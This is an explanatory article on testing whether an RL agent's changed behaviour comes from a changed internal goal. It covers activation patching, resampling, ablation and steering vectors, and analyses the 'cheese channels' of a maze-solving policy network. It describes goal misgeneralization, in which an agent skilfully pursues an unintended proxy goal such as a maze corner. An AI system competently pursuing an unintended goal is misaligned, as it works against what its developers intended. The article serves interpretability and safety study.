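# Testing whether a change in an agent's behaviour comes from a change in its internal goal: interventions on policy network activations

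## Three explanations of changed behaviour, and how interventions separate them

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Most modern agents choose actions using a policy network, a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Such an agent sometimes starts heading somewhere new, either because its surroundings differ from those in training or because someone has trained it further. To find out why, researchers can intervene on the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an observation. They overwrite some of these numbers, run the rest of the network as usual, and record the resulting action probabilities.

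The same change in behaviour can have several causes. The agent's goal may have changed. The goal may be the same, but the network may represent the scene differently. Or the agent may have been following no goal, only a habit such as "go up and right" that used to lead to the right place. In familiar surroundings, these three causes can produce identical behaviour, however long the agent is observed. They lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings, and each requires a different repair.

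### Policy networks, activations and channels

Much of the work in this area studies networks trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained these networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analysed the internal workings of one of them in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. At every step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: moving up, right, down or left, or doing nothing.

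The mouse's network has 15 convolutional layers between the picture and the probabilities. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the whole picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Each position in a channel corresponds to a place in the picture, so a large number in the upper left means that the filter responded to something in the upper left of the maze. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations for a single picture. Mini and colleagues found a few channels among these whose activity tracks the cheese's position, and those are the obvious place to start looking for a goal.

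Training sets the network's roughly 3.5 million weights, which then stay fixed, whereas the network computes new activations at every step. An intervention on activations is therefore temporary. Once the researcher stops overwriting them, the agent works as it did before, and the researcher can run it again on the same maze with a different edit. Retraining does not allow this, because it changes many weights at once and nobody knows beforehand which of them matter.

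### Goal misgeneralization

The original maze task puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner throughout training and randomized its position only afterwards. The mouse then ignored the cheese and went to the corner, skilfully finding its way through mazes it had never seen. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. The reward was correct, since the mouse received it only for reaching the cheese. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from the more ordinary failure of capability generalization, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings bumps into walls or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralization more worrying, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to do harm.

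An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal only if two conditions hold. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences. There must also be a proxy, another objective that coincides with the intended one during training but diverges from it later. For the mouse, the corner was a perfect proxy. Letting the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the upper right reduced the problem, but location remained a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues studied a network trained with a region of intermediate size, where the cheese lay somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. In new mazes, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

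Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. It compares two ways of accounting for a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces. One supposes that the agent is optimizing some reward function $R$; the other supposes that it is a mere device $d$ following a fixed policy:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

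The two $\eta$ are prior probabilities over reward functions and over devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when its reward in the new environment is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The definition worked as intended in a small gridworld where every free square was a possible goal. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that kept going to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when the researchers moved its starting point.

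Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to find. A more basic limit for the present question is that the definition concerns trajectories. A high probability means that the behaviour looks like the pursuit of some goal, but it does not identify what in the network produces that behaviour.

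### Goal, perception or shortcut

One explanation for why the mouse runs past the cheese to the corner is that its goal is now the corner. In that case, some activations in the network represent the corner's location, and the network uses both that location and the walls to choose its moves. If the walls were different, the mouse would take another route to the same corner.

A change in perception would produce the same outward behaviour. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese whenever the network detects it, but the network fails to detect cheese in an unfamiliar position. The mouse then behaves as it would in a maze without cheese, even though its goal has not changed.

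An action-selection shortcut is a rule that maps situations directly to moves without reference to any target. For example, a mouse following the rule "go up and right where the walls allow it" would often reach the upper right corner, even if nothing in the network represented that corner.

Satellite navigation in a car illustrates the difference. If somebody enters a new destination, every turn changes to suit it, wherever the car is. If somebody corrupts the map, the car ends up in the wrong street although the entered destination has not changed. A driver who has switched the device off and turns left at every junction may still arrive at the usual place for a while.

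Behavioural tests can rule out some explanations. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It might have been heading for the wall or just moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it each time, which rules out the wall as its destination.

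But the remaining candidate, "move right", is hard to classify. Langosco and colleagues call it a directional proxy and count it as a misgeneralized goal, because they define a goal as a pattern in behaviour. People who use "goal" to mean something inside the network are more likely to call it a shortcut. Both usages are defensible, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether an agent "has a goal" comes from people using the word differently. The permeable wall test cannot show whether there is a goal inside the network.

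Observing more behaviour may not settle the question either. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have long known that two different reward functions can make the same actions optimal in every situation observed so far. The ambiguity grows when the agent's perception may also be inaccurate. An odd trajectory can nearly always be explained by an odd goal with accurate perception, an ordinary goal with odd perception, or some combination of the two.

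### A working definition of a goal

This section uses a functional definition of "goal" that doesn't require an agent to want anything. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Such goals are easy to find in some agents. PlaNet, a planning agent, has one learned model that predicts the outcome of an action sequence and another that predicts the reward of that outcome, and it chooses its actions by searching with both models. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those representations are PlaNet's goals.

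The maze network is a single stack of layers from picture to action, with no such separate parts, and it was trained without any model of the environment. Ngo and colleagues point out that a network like this could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. They consider it an open question how far existing networks do so.

A somewhat weaker definition is more useful for experiments, because nobody can yet read predictions off a network with much confidence. Under this definition, a goal representation is a set of activations that carry information about which outcome the agent is heading for and steer its actions towards that outcome across different layouts. The navigation device's destination field fits this definition, even though nobody thinks the device wants to reach the destination.

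The definition requires both information about the target and influence on behaviour because neither is enough alone. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations and find that it recovers the position of the cheese. But Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the information a probe recovers may be there by coincidence, without the network using it. Plenty of activations also influence the next move without having anything to do with where the agent is going. The clause about different layouts excludes shortcuts such as a stored "go up", which leads to the target in some mazes and to a dead end in others.

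### Patching, resampling, ablation and steering

Let $x$ be an observation, $h(x)$ the activations of one layer for that observation, and $S$ a subset of those activations chosen by the researcher, for instance a few channels. The network gives action $a$ probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. This probability becomes $\pi(a\mid x;\,h_S\leftarrow v)$ when the researcher overwrites the activations in $S$ with the values $v$ and lets everything downstream compute as normal.

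Activation patching takes the new values from another run of the same network. The run that supplies them is the donor, $x_d$, and the run that receives them is the recipient, $x_r$:

$$\pi\big(a\mid x_r;\;h_S\leftarrow h_S(x_d)\big)$$

The choice of the two runs determines which activations patching can isolate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a run on "The Louvre is in" finds the activations that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language. The patch doesn't change what the two runs have in common. Similarly, in mazes, a donor that differs from the recipient only in the position of the cheese isolates activations that depend on where the cheese is, while a donor that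 differs only in its walls isolates activations that depend on the walls.

Resampling is activation patching with a donor drawn at random from the runs that share a stated feature $c$, such as the target's position. The quantity of interest is the average over draws from that pool $D(c)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_d\sim D(c)}\Big[\pi\big(a\mid x_r;\;h_S\leftarrow h_S(x_d)\big)\Big]$$

If the activations in $S$ matter only through the target's position, replacing them with values from any other maze with the target in the same position should leave the behaviour unchanged, and replacing them with values from mazes with the target elsewhere should redirect it. Mini and colleagues made both comparisons on the cheese channels. Terminology varies in the literature. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" to mean patching activations from a run on an altered input into a run on a normal one, without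 requiring the two inputs to have anything particular in common.

Ablation removes the information in the chosen activations instead of replacing it with other information. The researcher sets them to zero, or to their average over $N$ runs:

$$h_S\leftarrow 0\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_S\leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_S(x_i)$$

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such methods, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) prefer replacing activations with their average rather than with zero, because zero has no inherent meaning as an activation and may never occur in the network's ordinary operation. They describe ablation as having high recall and low precision, since it will catch nearly anything in $S$ that the task needs, relevant or not. An agent that no longer finds the cheese after an ablation may have lost its target, but it may equally have lost track of the walls. *reward-lens*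 (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score other models' outputs, accordingly treats patching between a contrasting pair of inputs as the normal case and recommends zero ablation when no such pair is available.

A steering vector adds to the activations where the other methods overwrite them. The researcher records two contrasting runs, takes the difference, and adds some multiple $\alpha$ of it while the agent acts:

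$$v=h(x_+)-h(x_-),\qquad h(x)\leftarrow h(x)+\alpha v$$

For the maze network Mini and colleagues took $x_+$ to be a maze with cheese and $x_-$ the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. It is worth working out what happens when they subtract this vector, so that $\alpha=-1$, at that very square:

$$h(x_+)-\big(h(x_+)-h(x_-)\big)=h(x_-)$$

At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, so it has the same effect on the later layers as deleting the cheese from the image. This equivalence no longer holds further along the route, where one has to observe what the agent does. But a vector whose name suggests that it weakens a desire for cheese can work by removing the cheese from what the agent perceives.

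### Total effect and mediated share

A researcher who suspects certain activations needs to measure how much of a change in behaviour goes through them. Statisticians studied this kind of problem long before there were policy networks, and Vig and colleagues, who applied the statisticians' methods to language models, retell an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease, but it also gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference between taking it and not taking it. Part of that effect is direct, and part passes through the aspirin. When a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, this is called mediation, and the variable is the mediator. In a policy network, the change of situation corresponds to the drug, and a chosen set of activations corresponds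 to the aspirin.

Activation patching lets researchers make comparisons on a network, as often as they like, that are impossible in a clinic. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, or give a patient the drug while keeping their aspirin consumption at what it would have been without the drug.

Let $Y(i,j)$ be the probability of some action of interest. The first index is 0 if the observation comes from the unchanged run and 1 if it comes from the changed run. The second index gives the source of the candidate activations in the same way. Patching is what makes the mixed cases $Y(0,1)$ and $Y(1,0)$ possible. Then

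$$\text{total effect}=Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{forward share}=\frac{Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)}{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)},\qquad \text{reverse share}=\frac{Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)}{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)}$$

The forward share is for a patch from the changed run into the unchanged one, and the reverse share is for a patch in the other direction. Each share is the patch's effect divided by the total effect, so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it reproduced the whole change. A share can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the wrong way. Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalise their patching effects the same way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

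In an invented example, a mouse at a junction moves towards target A with probability 0.9, but after a change in its situation, that probability falls to 0.2. A researcher suspects that a group of channels caused the drop and patches them in both directions.

| | Candidate activations from the unchanged run | Candidate activations from the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Observation from the unchanged run | 0.90 | 0.30 |
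| Observation from the changed run | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The total effect is a drop of 0.7 in the probability. Putting the changed activations into the unchanged run lowers the probability by 0.6, so the forward share is 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Putting the old activations back into the changed run raises it from 0.2 to 0.75, so the reverse share is 0.55/0.7, or 79%. To check whether overwriting any group of channels of that size would throw the mouse off course, the researcher patches an equal number of randomly chosen channels from the changed run into the unchanged one. The probability falls only to 0.88, a share of 3%.

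### Why the two directions can disagree

An experiment can correctly return 86% in one direction of patching and 79% in the other, because the candidate activations interact with the rest of the network. In the table, switching the candidate activations produces a drop of 0.60 with the old observation and 0.55 with the new one. The difference of 0.05 is the interaction, which one direction of patching counts as part of the effect through the candidates and the other counts as part of the effect elsewhere. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) writes out both ways of splitting a total effect into a direct and an indirect part, and both add up exactly. Here the effect is either 0.60 through the candidates and 0.10 elsewhere, or 0.55 through the candidates and 0.15 elsewhere. Neither split is the true one, since the decomposition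 is not unique when such an interaction is present, as *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes.

Large disagreements between the forward and reverse shares are more informative, because they indicate how groups of activations combine to produce the new behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two groups is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching one group into the unchanged run produces the whole change, so the forward share is 100%. Patching that group's old values back into the changed run has no effect, because the other group still carries the change, so the reverse share is zero. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both groups. Patching one group into the unchanged run has no effect, while restoring one group's old values in the changed run undoes the whole change, so the forward share is zero and the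 reverse share is 100%. A forward patch therefore tests whether the activations are sufficient for the new behaviour, and a reverse patch tests whether they are necessary, so a researcher who runs only one of the two can miss a component.

The shares also depend on the scale used to measure behaviour. Networks compute a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities only at the end, using a highly nonlinear formula. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a score may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, stay closer to the scores. On that scale, the invented example yields 85% forward, 69% reverse and 6% for the random channels. The forward figure hardly changes, but the gap between the directions more than doubles, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference between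 a share of 79% and one of 69%.

The shares of several groups also need not add up to 100%. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) splits the total effect into a direct effect, an indirect effect for each mediator, and a remainder that belongs to no single mediator. This remainder is sometimes small. Vig and colleagues intervened on attention heads, which are components that move information between words, in the early language model GPT-2. They found that the effects of the heads one at a time summed to within about 11% of the effect of all of them together. They took this as a sign that the heads work largely independently, but the channels of a policy network need not.

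### Why a high share does not yet identify a goal

The 86% share does not by itself show that the researcher has found the mouse's goal. If the researcher patches the network's last layer, which holds one score for each of the five actions, the patched run outputs exactly what the donor run did. The share is then 100% in both directions whatever caused the change in behaviour, because everything that influences the action passes through those scores.

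Patching in all the pixels of the donor's picture at the network's input also gives a share of 100%. Patching an entire layer always does the same if every path from picture to action runs through that layer. A high share therefore shows that the effect passes through the patched location, but not what that location holds. It could hold a description of the scene, a target, or an instruction such as "now go left", since any of these can mediate the effect.

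Patching activations near the output is especially likely to mislead, since changing a few of them can be enough to change the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. Patching only the later neuron restores the answer, even though that neuron normally depends on the early component, because the value copied from the donor run already contains the results of the earlier processing. Similarly, a channel late in a policy network can mediate 86% of a change in behaviour by passing on a decision that other activations made.

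Path patching helps sort out such chains. The researcher lets a patch influence one chosen downstream component and keeps the others at their original values, which shows whether a group of activations acts on the output directly or through a later group. This establishes the order of the groups, but whether the earlier one holds a target still depends on how it behaves in other mazes.

### What each explanation predicts over a hundred mazes

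The worked example used only one maze, which is not enough to distinguish "go to the new target" from "go up". If the new target is up from the junction, both lead to the same move, so patching either into the run would have the same effect.

A researcher could use a hundred mazes, each with the mouse at a junction open in all four directions. The first move towards the new target is up, down, left and right in 25 mazes each, and it always differs from the first move towards the old target. For each maze, the researcher takes the candidate activations from a donor run in which the agent heads for the new target's position in a maze with different walls. The researcher chooses these walls so that the donor's next move does not predict the correct move in the recipient, then patches the activations in and counts how often the favoured move is the first step towards the new target.

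If the candidates are a goal representation, the patched mouse's moves vary with the layout. It goes up in about 25 mazes, down in about 25, and so on, and each move is the right first step towards the target position in that maze. The patched mouse should be judged against how often the unpatched agent takes the right first step when a real target lies in that position. If the unpatched agent does so in only 90 mazes, the patched mouse can be expected to do so in at most 90.

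A fixed bias towards "up" gives the correct move in 25 mazes. Any other fixed habit does the same on average. For example, a mouse that goes up half the time and right half the time gets 12.5 correct moves from each direction. Activations that hold the donor's next move also score about 25, because that move is unrelated to the correct one. If moves vary at random from maze to maze, the standard deviation is a little over 4, so a count of 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. A patch with no effect scores close to zero, because the mouse keeps going to the old target. These figures depend on the junctions being open. In a maze of narrow corridors, a rule like "go up, or right if up is blocked" can score well above 25 because the walls leave few alternatives.

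A change in perception passes this test as easily as a change in goal does. If the patch makes the network register the cheese in a new place, a mouse that goes for cheese will go there in all hundred mazes, by whatever route the walls allow. To test for a change in perception, the researcher can compare the patch with an edit to the input image, moving or hiding the object and recording the action probabilities without intervening inside the network. If the patch works by altering what the network registers, its effects should match those of the edited image in each maze, including which alternative the mouse turns to when it abandons the old target. Mini and colleagues made this kind of comparison, measuring their own edits against the effect of moving the real cheese around the maze.

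| Explanation | Correct first moves after the patch, out of 100 | Comparison with moving or hiding the object in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Close to the number for a real target in that place; the direction varies with the layout | The mouse can change its destination with every object in view, where moving or hiding an object would have another effect |
| Perception change | Also close to that number, if the patch relocates the object | The patch and the edited picture have the same effect |
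| Action-selection shortcut | About 25, and exactly 25 for a constant "up" | Moving or hiding the object makes little difference to the habit |

The explanations are hardest to separate when a patch scores near the ceiling and also matches the effect of moving the object. A change in perception is then enough to explain the behaviour, but a changed goal is not ruled out. If all a mouse ever does with cheese is go to it, "where the cheese is" and "where to go" may be the same quantity inside the network, in which case no experiment on that mouse could distinguish them.

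The explanations are easier to separate when an agent has more than one possible target. Suppose a maze holds both cheese and a gem, and a patch sends a cheese-seeking mouse to the gem. The patch may only have hidden the cheese from the network, but that explanation fails if the unpatched mouse goes to the corner in a maze with a gem and no cheese. The patch may instead have made the network register the gem as cheese. Testing this requires a maze where cheese affects the mouse's behaviour in a second way. If cheese also blocks corridors and gems do not, a mouse that registers gems as cheese should start to avoid corridors with gems in them, while a mouse with a new goal should not.

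## The channels that track the cheese in a maze-solving network

The maze-solving mouse suits these tests because in unfamiliar mazes it sometimes runs to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, so its destination can differ from the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network whose activity tracks the cheese's position, and by overwriting them they could often send the mouse elsewhere. They describe these channels as a goal representation. Their experiments make a good case that the channels carry the cheese's position and that the network uses it. It is less clear whether this amounts to a goal, since a change in the network's information about where the cheese is explains most of the results without any change of goal.

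### The network and its training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea of a navigation task in which a location stands in for the intended goal to Hubinger in 2019. Langosco and colleagues built such a task by modifying the maze game in Procgen, OpenAI's collection of games with randomly generated levels, to confine the cheese to a region around the top right corner. They trained fifteen networks of the same design, one for each $n$ from 1 to 15, with the cheese on a random free square within the top right $n\times n$ squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with $n=5$.

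Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes lie on a 25-by-25 grid, with extra wall around the smaller ones. They contain no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The network has no memory and receives the whole maze as input at every step.

With a five-by-five cheese region, a mouse that ran to the corner and stopped there would often miss the cheese. Mini and colleagues point out in the discussion under their online write-up that "go to the top right region" therefore doesn't maximize the training reward. The network also had to locate the cheese, at least once the mouse was close. The networks with $n=1$ and $n=2$ had less need to do this, and they did not pursue cheese outside the top right five-by-five squares.

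### Which mazes send the mouse to the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore focused on mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with the cheese in its old training region, which left 5,239 runs.

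Always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese gives the right answer in 71.4% of these mazes. To improve on that, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits. Three distances raised the average accuracy to 82.4%:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
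- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse is less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances is larger. The distance to the corner matters most for the prediction, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it but stays above 81% when either of the others is removed. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese that lies well along its way to the corner, but in the other it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point.

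The two distances from the decision square are hard to separate because they have a correlation of 0.886. Mini and colleagues also tested the number of steps directly. They lengthened the path to the cheese in one maze while holding the other two distances constant, and the mouse became far less likely to choose the cheese. The evidence that the straight-line distance matters is weaker. Including it did not improve prediction in some regressions on a second batch of mazes. Across thirteen networks, from $n=3$ to $n=15$, more steps and a greater distance to the corner always predicted a lower chance of choosing the cheese, but the weight on the straight-line distance was zero in three networks and had the opposite sign in one.

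If the straight-line effect is real, a preference for earlier rewards does not explain it, because an agent with only that preference should care about the number of steps alone. Cheese just behind a wall may look close but be thirty steps away. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, and more generally that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues.

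The regression alone can't show that the network switches between goals. If the network responded less strongly to cheese in unfamiliar places, the mouse would also ignore cheese far from the corner. But the mouse's choice is fairly predictable from the layout, so there is something systematic to look for inside the network.

### Eleven channels picked by eye

One of the researchers searched a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. He looked through the channels affected by a steering vector that the researchers had already computed from mazes with and without cheese, and he noticed channel 55. Its activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and when he moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it.

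He then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues report that this reliably but subtly reduced the agent's tendency to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect on its behaviour. They looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that track the cheese in this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

Picking channels by eye favours those in which the cheese appears as a neat spot, and would miss a channel that encodes the cheese's position in a more diffuse pattern. It also doesn't reveal whether the rest of the network uses the position information visible in a channel, so the next step had to be an intervention.

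The structure of the network limits what information these channels can contain. Each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring positions, so by this layer a pixel can affect only the activations near its own position. A cheese pixel in the middle of the picture can affect about 100 of the 256 activations in a channel, and one in the top left corner can affect only 25. Each activation depends on a window of the picture that reaches roughly eight maze squares in each direction. In a large maze, when the cheese is far from the mouse, the activations around the cheese cannot depend on the mouse's position or on most of the walls between them.

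### The resampling test, step by step

The hypothesis was that the eleven channels influence behaviour only through the position of the cheese in the picture. For the mouse at a decision square, the resampling test of this hypothesis runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the recipient maze and note the most probable action.
2. Generate a donor maze with different walls but the cheese in the same position. Run the network on it and record the eleven channels, which hold 2,816 activations.
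3. Run the network on the recipient again, overwrite the eleven channels with the donor's values, leave the other 117 channels alone, and let the later layers finish.
4. Check whether the most probable action has changed.
5. Repeat with a donor maze whose cheese lies somewhere else.

Mini and colleagues found that, across 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of that size.

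A better yardstick for the 40% than 100% would be how often the most probable action changes when someone moves the cheese in the picture itself. Moving the cheese often leaves the action unchanged, because a junction has only a few exits and the new position often lies down the same branch as the old one. The mouse also ignores real cheese in some positions, so a patch that moved the cheese to one of them would leave a mouse that was heading for the corner on the same course.

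The figure is also limited because it counts every change of action, including changes in the wrong direction. Evidence about direction comes from individual mazes. The patched mouse went to the location of the donor's cheese when that location was near the top right corner, but tended to ignore it when it was far from the corner. In a larger set of examples with the donor's cheese at the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right instead.

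The 11% is not negligible either, because the hypothesis predicts no change when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position. The walls near the cheese are an obvious candidate, since they fall within the window that each activation depends on.

### A weaker result over all squares

In a second version of the test, the researchers placed the mouse on every free square in 30 mazes and measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities on average. As a control, they resampled eleven randomly chosen channels from the remaining 117. In the "any location" condition, the donor could be any other maze, wherever its cheese was.

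| Resampled channels | Donor with cheese in the same location | Donor with cheese in any location |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The control supports part of the hypothesis, because it shows that sensitivity to the cheese's position is not a general feature of the layer. When the donor's cheese is in a different position, the effect increases by nearly half for the cheese channels but barely changes for the random channels.

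But if the channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88% effect should be close to zero. Instead, it is 70% of the effect for donors with cheese in any location, and it is larger than the corresponding effect for channels the hypothesis doesn't cover.

Mini and colleagues say these numbers are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the action probabilities, so any disturbance there would have a larger effect. A small comparison is consistent with this. Resampling channel 55 alone gave changes of 0.18% for the same location and 0.31% for a different one, while channel 52, chosen at random, gave 0.06% in both conditions. A larger influence would explain why the cheese channels score higher than the random ones in the first column, but it would not show what else the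 cheese channels carry.

The researchers also distrust the measure because it treats many trivial changes and a few pivotal ones alike, which seems a fair complaint. In a maze without loops, most squares lie in corridors where the sensible move is the same whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner. Averaging over all squares dilutes the effect at the few where the destination matters. A reader of the write-up suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it. Dilution explains why all four percentages are small, but it does less to explain why so much of the effect remains when the cheese's position matches.

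### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

Resampling replaces thousands of activations with values from another maze. Mini and colleagues also tried a much smaller edit. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the place in the maze that matched the edited activation's position, even going past the real cheese.

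The value is far outside the normal range, since channel 55 usually marks the cheese with about 0.6. The researchers tuned the strength by hand on one maze. They also tried replacing the whole channel with a uniform negative background and one large positive value at the target. According to Mini and colleagues, this redirected the mouse about as well and slightly reduced its attraction to the real cheese, presumably because it erased the real cheese's mark in that channel.

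To measure retargeting across whole mazes, they needed a score that did not automatically punish distant targets. They took the direct route from the start $s_0$ to the target $s_t$, with actions $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ along the way, and computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t)=\big(\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\cdot\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\cdots\pi(a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1})\big)^{1/t}$$

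A mouse that takes the right action with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps has a 35% chance of completing the route without a deviation. Its normalized path probability is 0.9, and would be the same for a fifty-step route.

The score can be high even when the mouse usually takes a decisive wrong turn. Suppose a mouse follows nine of the ten steps with certainty but takes the correct branch at the one junction only 5% of the time. It nearly always ends up in the wrong place, but its score is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 0.74.

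With the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all accessible squares in 13-by-13 mazes. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695. This gain compounds along a route. If the probability of each step equalled the average score, the chance of completing a ten-step route directly would rise from about 1.3% to 2.6%.

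Retargeting works best near the path from the start to the top right corner, where the mouse tends to go anyway, and gets worse with distance from that path. Before these measurements, one of the researchers guessed from experience, in the discussion of the write-up, that he could send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%.

Mini and colleagues compared each target's score after the edit with the unedited network's score for the same square. On average, the edit raised the score at every distance from the path to the corner. A stronger habit of going up and right might explain the pattern above, but it would not produce this increase.

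### Redundancy, and why real cheese works better

Setting channel 55 to zero had only a subtle effect because the other ten channels still marked the cheese's position. A researcher who had relied on ablation might have concluded that channel 55 hardly mattered, although a large value in that channel alone can redirect the mouse.

The channels do not all affect the mouse in the same way. Mini and colleagues found that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The mouse also navigated competently when given contradictory signals, which they note it might have handled badly. When they edited channel 55 in a maze with cheese, one channel marked the new target and ten still marked the old one.

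None of the edits matched the effect of placing cheese on the target square. Mini and colleagues infer that the network contains cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. This is plausible because they chose the channels by eye.

The edit may also fall short because later layers respond less well to a crude imitation of cheese, even if only the eleven channels matter. Real cheese produces a patch of moderate values with a different shape in each channel, whereas the edit puts one unnaturally large number at a single point. The 16-by-16 grid also does not line up exactly with the 25-by-25 maze. Copying the eleven channels from a run with real cheese at the target would avoid both problems, and any remaining shortfall would then point more clearly to other channels.

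### A goal, or the perceived position of the cheese

Mini and colleagues have a reasonable case for the term "goal representation". The channels encode the location of the cheese, which the mouse pursues, and the encoded location affects where the mouse goes. Changing that location also leads to a new route through the maze, which a stored sequence of moves could not produce.

A reader of the write-up asked why Mini and colleagues treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they mean a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target area, which follows the cheese if there is any. In this sense, changing where the network registers the cheese is one way of changing the motivation. They added that any motivation must break down into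 simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation on its own. They also argued that the channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each acts as a perceptual gate to its own piece of the cheese-seeking computation.

The reader accepted that editing the perceived position redirects this mouse, but doubted that it would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing a belief can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. He preferred to keep the word "values" for parts of an agent that can be modified to control it reliably. The researchers agreed that redirecting an advanced system this way was probably impractical, and said they were more interested in how training forms motivations.

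The dispute is partly about words, but the experiments favour the perceptual reading over the view that the channels hold the mouse's destination. The patched mouse treats the new location much as it treats real cheese, including ignoring it when it is far from the top right corner. When the donor's cheese was at the bottom right, the mouse still mostly went to the top right, though it should have gone to the bottom right if the patch had replaced its destination.

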